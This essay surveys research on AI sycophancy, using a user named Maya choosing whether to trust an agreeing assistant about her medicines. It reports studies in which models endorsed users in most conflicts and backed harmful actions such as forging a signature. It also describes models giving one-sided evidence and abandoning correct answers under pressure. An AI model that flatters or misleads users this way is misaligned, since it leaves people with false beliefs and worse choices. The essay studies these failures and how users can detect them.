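If Maya has good grounds for her opinion, she seems entitled to think better of a source that shares it. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) showed that a rational reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is should think better of it when its reports match what she already expected. In their model, newspapers therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs to seem accurate, which can leave everyone worse off.

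Suppose Maya is 80% sure that her medicines are safe together. She thinks it equally likely that a source is accurate, meaning right 90% of the time, or poor, meaning right half the time. The source doesn't know her opinion. An accurate source will agree with her with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If it agrees, the probability that it is accurate rises to

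0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 0.60.

Her credence that the medicines are safe also rises, from 0.80 to 0.90. This is not circular, because agreement is more likely if she is right and the source is accurate, so it supports both conclusions. If she had no opinion, with a credence of 0.5, both kinds of source would be equally likely to say "safe", and she would learn nothing from the answer about the source's quality.

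A user who reasons this way trusts a source less when it disagrees with her. If it warns her, her estimate of the probability that it is accurate should fall from 0.50 to 0.34, given what she knows, even if the warning is correct. Raters who can't check an answer are in the same position, so training can reward agreement even if none of them is vain or careless.

Later evidence can correct the mistake. If Maya learns from her doctor that the medicines do interact, the source that warned her has a 64% probability of being accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less bias when readers receive independent evidence about what happened. Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, an account of their work, explains that a news company has a stronger incentive to tell the truth when the truth is likely to come out. Anthropic's figures for Claude show a similar pattern. Sycophancy was far more common in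 conversations about relationships and spirituality than overall, and an adviser's mistakes on those subjects seldom come to light. But it is also often hard to say what the right answer was on those subjects.

Maya can't infer that a source is accurate from its agreement if it agrees because she has revealed her opinion. If sources always agree with any opinion she reveals, an accurate source and a poor one both agree with probability 1, so the probability that hers is accurate stays at 0.50. If both kinds agree automatically in 60% of conversations, that probability rises only to 0.53.

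Maya usually won't know whether she is dealing with such a source. Suppose she assigns a probability of 0.4 that the source is accurate, 0.4 that it is poor and 0.2 that it is a pleaser, which agrees with every opinion she reveals. She tells it her opinions on a series of unrelated questions, and is 80% sure of each opinion. The table compares her with someone who considers only accurate and poor sources.

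| Agreements in a row | Probability that the source is accurate, ignoring pleasers | Probability that it is accurate, allowing for pleasers | Probability that it is a pleaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

After ten agreements in a row, someone who ignores the possibility of flattery will be almost certain that the source is accurate. Maya, who allows for that possibility, should be almost as certain that the source is a flatterer. If Maya is right about 80% of the time, an accurate source should disagree with her on about one question in four, so ten agreements in a row are suspicious.

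Sycophancy is a problem for the reductionist's demand that a user have positive reasons for trusting an assistant. A user who has never heard of sycophancy could give as her reason that the assistant has agreed with her ten times. That would be reasonable from her point of view, and it wouldn't depend on anyone else's testimony. But a sycophantic assistant would have agreed with her however little it knew, so the demand doesn't protect her unless she has checked its answers against something other than her own opinion.

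## What do pleasing answers do to users' beliefs and trust?

If Maya's assistant often agrees with her automatically, its agreement should make her only slightly more confident, and she shouldn't trust the assistant more for agreeing. Researchers have tested what people do in similar situations, but most of the experiments concern quarrels and politics rather than medicines, and they measure how sure people feel more often than whether they are right.

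### How often assistants take the user's side

In the best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse something a user has done or plans to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum about personal conflicts that ELEPHANT also used, this time only posts whose writers the forum had blamed. The models still sided with the writer in 51% of these conflicts. They endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

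The study's main result, that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, refers to a difference in percentage points. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* instead took it to mean that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view. On the requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline, which The Decoder reads as 38 to 55 percentage points. The average difference was 48 points, so the models endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as the human advisers. A relative increase of 48% would have made the rate only 58%.

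Stanford (2026), the university where most of the researchers work, reports that the 49% figure combines the advice requests with the Reddit posts. This is further evidence that the figure is in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero is undefined.

Cheng and colleagues calculated the 87% only from responses that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which for the median model left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. The preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reports that models still endorsed users far more than people did when the researchers counted the other responses in different ways. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts, so any model that ever disagreed with the forum would look more lenient than people. Occasional disagreement would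 hardly produce a rate of 51%, though. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

In July, *Science* published a letter about the human baseline, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (Meng, 2026). Meng accepted that the experiments establish a causal link between affirming answers and users' behaviour, but objected that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not show how people talk in real life, where they also flatter each other (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the role people expect AI to play. They had chosen judges with no stake in the conflict because people often see AI as a neutral outsider. Their results also held when they used paid online workers as the baseline. They left open whether friends and relatives would side with the user more or less often.

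Meng's point matters to anyone asking whether assistants flatter more than friends do. It matters less to Maya, who wants an outside opinion. Even if her friends would also have told her the medicines were safe regardless of the facts, the assistant's answer would be no more informative. The objection also doesn't affect the rest of the study, which compares groups of users with each other.

### More certain of being right

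Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They registered their analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. Each read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or said they were in the wrong. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, all participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how the average ratings of participants who received approval differed from those of the others.

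| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The third experiment is the most realistic and found the smallest effects. Participants in the first two had no memories of the conflict to compare with the reply, which probably explains why it influenced them more. Still, in the third, one conversation changed how people judged events they had lived through. Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, the two groups should have behaved about equally well in their conflicts. The difference in their ratings therefore came from the chatbots.

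The effect appeared in participants' messages to the other person in the conflict as well as in their ratings. Of those who had received a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval. One possible reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often. Cheng and colleagues describe both analyses as exploratory.

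Neither a warm tone nor the label "AI" significantly changed how much a reply influenced people's judgements, although participants trusted the same text less and thought it was worse when they believed an AI had written it. If this also holds for factual questions, Maya's general suspicion of AI may not protect her from being swayed when it agrees with her.

### Agreement compared with what?

These results come from an experiment that compared approval with condemnation. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. The experiment by itself therefore can't show whether approval made people more certain or condemnation made them less so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and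 explain that participants often took "neutral" replies as approval.

A later paper, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), compared a sycophantic chatbot that supported the user's views with a neutral one that gave several perspectives without taking sides and a challenging one that offered counterarguments. Over three weeks of conversations, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people, in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, compared with a neutral one, didn't make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective.

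Much of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the critical chatbot lowering people's confidence. But the two projects had different questions, and finding no significant difference between neutral and sycophantic answers doesn't prove that they have the same effect.

Sycophancy can still do harm under this interpretation. Even if an assistant doesn't make Maya more confident, it can fail her by leaving out the warning that would have changed her mind.

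Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Attitudes changed mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. This fits the number-sequence experiment, in which true but selected examples were enough to make people overconfident. An assistant that gave Maya only the reassuring half of the evidence, in a dry tone, could mislead her more than one that praised her question.

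In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy proposals with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline version had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version affirmed first and raised concerns gently, and the "hard-sycophantic" version was told never to say that the user was wrong. People changed their rating of a proposal in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between versions.

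However, this measure counts any change of opinion, whether from "agree" to "strongly agree" or from "agree" to "neutral", so two chatbots could push people in opposite directions and get the same score. Opinions became stronger in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26% to 28% of discussions with the other three. Naveed and Fain report these percentages only as a description, but the direction of the difference is consistent with Rathje and colleagues' results.

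Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. This difference was statistically significant, but the overall difference between the four versions was not after correcting for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell in 9.7% of discussions with the hard-sycophantic version, which is hard to explain if more agreement always makes people surer. With about 50 people per version and an average of 3.4 exchanges per discussion, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

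The baseline assistant was also far from neutral. On one set of two-choice test questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic one. The experiment can therefore show the effect of making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable, but not the effect of making a neutral one sycophantic.

### Do people trust an assistant more because it agrees?

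Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an approving chatbot modestly more than a critical one. In the live chat, they trusted the approving chatbot's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more. They also rated its answers as better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Developers who train a model on such ratings would reward the same answers that made people less willing to apologise.

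Naveed and Fain also found that people prefer agreement to criticism. On a five-point scale, the objective version scored 3.73 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the baseline. Participants also rated it less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other versions. But the two sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures. With the baseline already above 4, they had little room to do so.

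Naveed and Fain also ran the four versions through published tests of sycophancy and accuracy, which show what users had been rating.

| Version | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Excused both sides of the same conflict | Correct answers without pressure | Correct answers after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 20% | 19% | 53% | 82% |
| Baseline | 78% | 50% | 25% | 54% | 60% |
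| Soft-sycophantic | 94% | 59% | 41% | 54% | 45% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 94% | 72% | 63% | 54% | 9% |

The last two columns come from different sets of questions, so they don't show that the objective version became more accurate under pressure. They can be used to compare versions within each column. The versions were almost equally accurate on neutral questions, but when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended with the right answer 82% of the time and the hard-sycophantic version 9% of the time. Maya could therefore test all four versions with open questions about medicines and find no difference between them.

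Naveed and Fain call the mismatch between these test results and users' ratings the "accuracy-approval gap". Participants had no opportunity to see that the objective version was more accurate, although the name suggests that they marked it down despite its accuracy. Their three discussions were about content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, topics with no answer key. People who are confident of their opinion can also have some reason to think less of a source that contradicts it, as the newspaper model showed. Naveed and Fain say that their participants did not knowingly prefer incorrect answers.

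It is also unclear whether the objective version scored badly because it disagreed with participants, because it was curt, or both. Its instructions told it to be direct, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are trying to separate these possibilities. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes their distinction between numerical sycophancy, which moves the answer towards the user's belief, and verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery and reassurance. In an experiment that is still under way, they plan to vary the two separately and measure how much weight people give to the AI's answer.

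Existing evidence suggests that the effect of agreement on trust depends on how friendly the chatbot is. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that varied a chatbot's friendliness and whether it adapted its opinion to the user's. Adapting to the user's opinion made a friendly chatbot seem less authentic and reduced trust, but made a less friendly one seem more authentic and increased trust. People may have taken agreement as a considered judgement when the chatbot was reserved, and as part of its friendly manner when it was effusive.

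Cheng and colleagues' first experiment offers some support for this. Their estimates imply that approval raised trust in the AI's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was neutral in tone, but hardly at all when it was warm. The result was only just statistically significant. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people thought they were, so it may affect whether people trust the AI but not whether they accept its verdict.

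Choosing an assistant is also different from trusting it. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice, and less likely than those who chose the challenging chatbot to say it gave the most objective advice. So at least some people choose a sycophantic assistant for reasons other than thinking it is the best source of information.

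### Do users notice?

Users can lose trust in a sycophantic assistant when they can see its mistakes. In an early study, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), Carro gave participants factual questions and either the standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic. They had to use the model at first, but could later stop if they didn't find it trustworthy. Participants with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less, and they relied on it less. The questions had definite answers that participants could check, unlike questions about personal conflicts or policy. The study is old by AI standards, but users have the same reason to distrust any model that endorses a claim they can see is false.

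Sycophantic answers can mislead users who know too little to spot the mistakes in them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo et al., 2025), 24 novices used two chatbots, one much more sycophantic than the other, to help them find faults in machine-learning models. With the more sycophantic chatbot, they were less likely to correct their misconceptions and spent longer relying on unhelpful answers. Most did not notice its excessive sycophancy. The sample is small, but each person used both chatbots, which reduces the effect of differences in ability between people.

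Like Carro's questions, Bo and colleagues' task had right and wrong solutions. But a novice who misunderstands the problem may not recognise a wrong solution, and may blame herself or the task's difficulty when it fails. Maya is more like these novices. Whether two medicines interact is a factual matter, but she can't tell by looking at the tablets, and if she takes them and feels well, she may wrongly conclude that the assistant was right.

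Cheng and colleagues checked what participants wrote about the chatbot afterwards for signs that they had noticed its bias. In the preprint, 7% of people with the approving chatbot and 8% of those with the critical one described it as objective or unbiased without being asked, a difference that was not significant. Approval therefore didn't noticeably reduce the number who praised the chatbot's objectivity. The percentages are too small to show what most participants thought, since someone who found the chatbot biased might not have mentioned it. Rathje and colleagues found a clearer difference, with people seeing sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

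In the second experiment by Cheng and colleagues, approving replies had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Seeming objective may make flattery more persuasive. But the researchers measured this impression rather than assigning it at random, so people could also have judged the adviser objective because its reply had convinced them.

People can notice that an assistant is agreeable without realising that its agreement carries little information. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants directly how much their chatbot had validated and challenged them, the answers broadly matched how the chatbots had been instructed to behave. But to discount the agreement, participants would also have needed to suspect that the chatbot would have agreed with the opposite view, and one friendly conversation gives little reason to suspect this.

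Some users notice when an assistant is being sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy: How Users Flag and Respond* (2026) analyses Reddit discussions in which people describe catching sycophantic answers, for instance by comparing assistants or testing one for inconsistency. Much as researchers do, these users change the question or the assistant and check whether the answer changes. Some people in the discussions, especially those coping with trauma or isolation, valued the affirmation as emotional support. The study can't show how common detection is, because people who never noticed sycophancy had no reason to join the discussions.

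### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but people may use the same assistant for years. Ibrahim and colleagues' longest study followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks. It used three chatbots, all running on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to act unwisely, so that uncritical support could do harm.

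People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it from the start, and the feeling grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between their inclination to ask the chatbot and to ask those close to them was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale.

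They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small, at 0.20 times the typical spread of individual scores (a measure called Cohen's d). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one from the neutral group would be more satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs confirmation. The comparison also doesn't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

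The researchers think that the sycophantic chatbot made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. In the neutral group, people felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, this gap was only 0.13 points, and it statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't randomly vary how understood people felt. Contrary to predictions, the sycophantic chatbot didn't make people less intellectually humble than the neutral one did, or make them rate themselves significantly higher relative to the average person. Rathje and colleagues had reported that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's self-ratings, so here too the result may depend on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with.

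People with the sycophantic chatbot reported being less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group, but spending about as much time with others. In a second experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On average, people added about 15 words with the objective version and about 7 with the soft-sycophantic one. Another AI model graded the final emails and found no significant difference in quality between versions. The emails were short and fairly easy, and the chatbots could only comment on them, so even a flattering assistant may have found enough to correct.

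Another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments suggests how agreement could affect what a person learns, even if it doesn't change her confidence. In it, 592 people each named someone they would normally ask for advice, then discussed their problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26), and expected that it would take more effort to make the person they had named understand (d = 0.18). These differences are small, and the experiment didn't track whom people went on to ask. But if Maya feels the same way after her assistant's "yes", she may not call the pharmacist, who could have told her whether it was true.

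## When can a user still learn from an assistant inclined to please?

Even an assistant that agrees with Maya about everything can help her gain knowledge, as long as she can check its claims herself. Suppose it tells her that her two medicines are safe together and that she can confirm this in the leaflet in the box. When she finds the sentence there, the leaflet gives her a good reason for her belief. The assistant only told her where to look, so it doesn't matter whether it drew on pharmacology or just agreed with her.

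### Claims the user can check

Answers from an assistant inclined to please are most useful when they are hard to find but easy to check. Working out by hand whether 8,051 is prime takes a while, but if an assistant claims that it equals 83 × 97, anyone can check the multiplication in a minute.

An assistant's reassurance is harder to check than its warning. To confirm that the leaflet warns against her cold remedy, Maya needs to find one sentence, but to confirm that it contains no such warning, she has to read the whole leaflet and recognise her remedy under its chemical name. A pleasing answer about safety is usually a claim that there is no warning, so few people will finish checking it. Maya also has to check without the assistant, because if she photographs the leaflet and asks whether it supports her, she is relying on the assistant's word again.

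### Arguments and observations within reach

People can judge some claims by looking or thinking, even without a written source to check. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines standing in front of Monet's *Haystacks*, bored by Impressionism and wanting to sound clever. He remarks that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the village and sees that this is true. When Landes confesses that he made the remark up, she still has reason to believe it, because she no longer depends on his word.

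Landes contrasts this with a friend who likes people to think he is an insomniac and says he slept three hours. If Landes knows that this friend always understates his sleep, he can infer that the friend slept longer than that. If the friend picked the number without any idea how long he slept, Landes learns nothing, and he can't go back and watch the friend sleep to check. The painting is within what Landes calls our "epistemic reach", the things we could learn for ourselves with enough motivation, time and effort. How long the friend slept is outside it. Landes concludes that people can use language models responsibly for matters within their reach, even if everything the models produce is bullshit.

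Like the friend's random number, a "yes" from an assistant inclined to please gives Maya almost no information when she can't check it herself.

Landes counts even new facts of physics as within his reach, since he could train for years and run the experiments. By that standard, pharmacology is within Maya's reach too, but she has a cold and wants to take the remedy tonight. For her purposes, only what she can settle before then should count as within her reach.

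Landes also includes moral questions. He asked GPT-4o about a moral dilemma and found its advice so insightful that his doubts disappeared. If he could see for himself why the advice was right, he didn't have to trust the model. But a sycophantic assistant can mislead even someone who checks every reason it gives, because it may give only the reasons on one side.

Suppose Maya tells an assistant that she wants to leave her job to open a café, and it gives her five reasons in favour, such as her savings and an empty shop nearby. She checks all five and finds them true and relevant. But there may be five equally good reasons against the plan that she has not checked, so she still doesn't know whether the reasons in favour outweigh those against. She has broken what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, the rule that we should base a judgement on all the relevant evidence available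 to us. The number of reasons should not impress her either, since the assistant could have found five for staying in her job.

Landes's companion could see the whole canvas and notice what he left out. Maya has a list of arguments, which does not show where objections are missing. To learn from it, she must also be able to find those objections, which is hard for her because they count against something she wants.

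### Praise, moral verdicts and advice

Maya may find out that two medicines interact if she takes them together. But if she sends an unfair letter of complaint, or breaks with her brother over a quarrel that was mostly her fault, later events probably won't show her that she was wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should rely on other people's word about morality. Alison Hills, a leading critic of doing so, describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat and has begun to see that eating it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this. But Eleanor can't explain why it is wrong or work out what that implies about leather shoes. She lacks moral understanding, which Hills thinks matters more than knowledge, both for acting well and for being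 a good person.

Optimists reply that relying on others is sometimes the responsible choice. Karen Jones gives the example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is poor at recognising it, so he learns to trust the women he lives with when they tell him a remark was sexist. David Enoch argues that if a friend is more likely than I am to be right about whether an action would wrong someone, I should defer to her, because otherwise I expose other people to a greater risk of being wronged.

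Sycophancy damages the optimists' case more than the pessimists'. Peter defers to the women because he knows that his own judgement is skewed and theirs is not. If he instead asks a sycophantic assistant and reveals that he thought the remark harmless, he gets his own skewed judgement back with someone else's apparent authority. Enoch's argument then gives him no reason to defer, because the assistant is no more likely than Peter to be right. Optimists also need a way to recognise a good moral adviser. People can judge a doctor by how many patients recovered, but they mostly judge moral advisers by whether their verdicts seem correct, and a flatterer's verdicts will usually seem correct to the person being flattered.

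A pessimist can still use an assistant as a source of considerations to think through. This is also the best use of its comments on Maya's letter of complaint. Bare praise doesn't help her, but if the assistant says that the second paragraph gives the date of each phone call, she can check this and decide whether a pharmacy manager would find the dates useful.

Cody Turner and Nir Eisikovits, in *Programmed to please* (2026), distinguish the epistemic harms of AI sycophancy from the moral ones. The two kinds of harm can occur separately. If an assistant tells Maya that she was right about the quarrel when she was wrong, she has a false belief, and her brother may never get an apology. Even if she was right and her belief is true, she has had no practice in seeing the quarrel from his side, which she will need next time. Turner, an ethicist at Bentley University, also told Scientific American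 that sycophantic AI can damage people's abilities. In the same article, the psychologist Anat Perry says that real people's advice brings "social friction", which is unpleasant but teaches us something. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are consistent with the worry about lost abilities, since people were less willing to make amends after approval than after criticism, but a single conversation can't show a lasting loss.

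### Plutarch's tests

The same problem arises with people. In *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, written around AD 100, the Greek essayist Plutarch observes that friends also praise and agree with us, so we can't identify a flatterer by agreement alone.

Plutarch recommends looking for constancy. A friend's tastes and judgements stay the same, whereas a flatterer changes his to match his company. Plutarch says he has no use for a friend who changes and nods whenever he does, because his shadow does that better. He therefore suggests testing people by pretending to change our minds. If we announce that we are giving up politics for a quiet life, a flatterer will say that we should have escaped the turmoil long ago. If we then return to politics, he will call the quiet life inglorious.

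If a suspected flatterer asks us to correct his work, Plutarch suggests making absurd corrections to see whether he accepts them. He also warns that clever flatterers imitate frankness. They scold a man for his haircut or his neglected dog but ignore his serious faults. Plutarch compares this to using a surgeon's knife to trim the hair and nails of a patient with tumours.

These tests are easier to run on an assistant than on a courtier, who may remember last week's opinion and suspect a trap. Maya can start a new conversation, with memory turned off, and present the opposite view. She can also give one of the phone calls in her letter an impossible date, such as 31 June, before asking what the assistant thinks of the letter. If it praises her accuracy, it may be flattering her or may have missed the mistake, but either way she shouldn't rely on the praise.

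### Leaving one's opinion out

The simplest method is to ask without revealing a view. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) asked 14 open-weight models 42,608 factual questions, with or without a correct or incorrect opinion in one of 21 wordings. Without an opinion, the models answered about 57% of the questions correctly. When the user wrote "we think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer, this fell to 28%. The question in that wording was also about what "we" think, so some models may have taken it as a request to continue the user's line of thought. The next most harmful wording, which credited the wrong answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points.

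A user who withholds her opinion also loses a chance to correct the model. When a model had been wrong on its own and the user supplied the correct answer, the model adopted that answer 53% of the time on average. The user learned nothing from these corrections, however, because she had supplied them.

Users can get somewhat less sycophantic answers by turning a statement into a question. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared the two forms in controlled experiments in *Ask Don't Tell*. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, they tested 440 prompt variations and found 24% less "agreement bias" when they rephrased statements as questions.

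Phrasing a request as a question is not enough to prevent a sycophantic answer if the user has already revealed her view. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers, and allowed them to answer only yes or no. When he put "I've settled on Luna" before the question "Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, with increases in all but one model.

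Even a question that states no preference can make one answer more likely. The models said yes 48% of the time when asked "Is Luna the better choice?" and 71% of the time when asked "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh also asked the same questions about the rival name, so the models must often have approved both. Someone who asks whether she should take the job in Leeds may get a yes that she would also have got for the job in York. When the question named both options and asked whether one was better, the models said yes 31% of the time.

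Sounding unsure doesn't reliably help either. On factual questions, Seo and colleagues found that hesitant opinions influenced models least. But in Parikh's tests on personal decisions, "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27 points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?". Models may read the "maybe" version as asking only whether Luna could be better, but a gap of about 21 points remained with a wording that makes this reading less likely. Many newer models are not swayed by "right?" but still favor the user's preference. With GPT-5.6-Luna, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 28 points compared with a neutral question, while stating a decision raised it by 48. A developer who tested only "right?" would wrongly conclude that the model was no longer sycophantic.

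If Maya can keep her view out of both the conversation and the assistant's memory, the answer no longer depends on her opinion. It is then as sensitive to the truth as the assistant's knowledge of pharmacology is, which restores the condition that a pleasing answer most clearly violates.

### Arguing the opposite

When a sycophantic assistant disagrees, its disagreement is as strong as evidence as a frank assistant's, and Maya can use this by pretending to believe that her medicines interact. The table uses the earlier example, in which her credence starts at 0.6 and the assistant agrees automatically 60% of the time. It also assumes that the assistant is always frank when she gives no opinion.

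| What Maya tells the assistant | Her credence if it answers "safe" | Her credence if it answers "they interact" |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks they are safe | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| She thinks they interact | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0.93 | 0.14 |

If she pretends to think the medicines are unsafe, the assistant can contradict her with good news. But if they are safe, it will do so only 36% of the time, and when it doesn't, she learns little. If she states her real view, that they are safe, it can contradict her with bad news, which matters more for her safety. Saying nothing gives her both advantages, so pretending is mainly useful for testing the assistant.

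Bhalla and Gligorić reduced sycophancy with ten worked examples that lead models to consider the opposite view themselves. In each example, the model also reasons from general knowledge and says what it would answer if it ignored the user, before giving its final answer. When users sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score on their SWAY measure fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Without the examples, it gave an answer about 25 times as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. With them, the two rates were almost equal. Llama 4 Scout's score fell from 0.56 to 0.06, but Gemma 3 4B's remained at 0.37, meaning that it still gave an answer more than twice as often when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it.

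This didn't stop the models from responding to evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed its answers when Bhalla and Gligorić added facts for or against a claim. But they tested one-word answers to contested questions, and few users will write ten worked examples before asking about a cold remedy.

Maya can more easily ask for the strongest case against her plan. The assistant will produce a case against anything on request, so the fact that it produces one against the café shouldn't make her doubt the plan. But she can judge for herself the reasons it gives, which a flattering answer would have left out. This partly meets the requirement of total evidence.

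### Hiding which side is one's own

A user asking about a quarrel or creative work can hide her own involvement. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes, each with a full account from both parties. For each dispute, they gave the models the same two accounts and changed only their order and which one was labelled "my side".

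On average, labelling a party as the user multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would support them by about 11,000 (9.34 on a logarithmic scale). If the model had a 1% chance of siding with a person labelled as the user's opponent, it would have a 99% chance of siding with the same person labelled as the user. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B was even more biased.

Both models remained significantly biased when told to ignore which side was the user's or to answer as if they didn't know. Christian and Mazor therefore removed that information by calling the parties "Person D" and "Person Q", then showed the resulting verdict to the original model. GPT-4.1 followed this blind verdict 79% of the time and Qwen 85%, and both tended to follow it more readily when it favoured the user. They interpret this as partly intentional sycophancy, but the label may simply have influenced the model a second time. Either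 way, Maya should remove the labels herself instead of asking the assistant to disregard them.

Both models are old, and the experiment gave them a fair account from each side, which someone in a quarrel may struggle to write. Changing the names does not help if one person's story has all the sympathetic details. The method also works less well for factual claims, because a wrong answer credited to a friend or an expert can still mislead a model, as Seo and colleagues found.

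When a user successfully hides that they wrote something, the assistant regains the impartiality that Peter needed from the women he lived with. Its praise is also more likely to have grounds. If an assistant praises a complaint letter without knowing that Maya wrote it, it is more likely to be responding to the letter's qualities than to her feelings about it. It may still praise nearly every letter, so she should include a weak one for comparison.

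### Asking for criticism

Some users tell the assistant to be critical. About 8% of the discussions covered by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) concerned custom prompts or instructions against sycophancy.

The results depend heavily on the wording and the model. In *SyPS*, Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) presented the same situations to nine open-weight models in eight ways. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often increased sycophancy, and an instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it. But when Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, it became biased against the user, multiplying the odds for the other party by about 380. The plain instruction that Bhalla and Gligorić found unreliable made Llama more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree too much.

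More careful instructions can do better. *FIGS* (2026) reports that a calibrated prompt reduced sycophancy in all four models in a multi-turn test. The test also counted failures to validate the user when validation was due.

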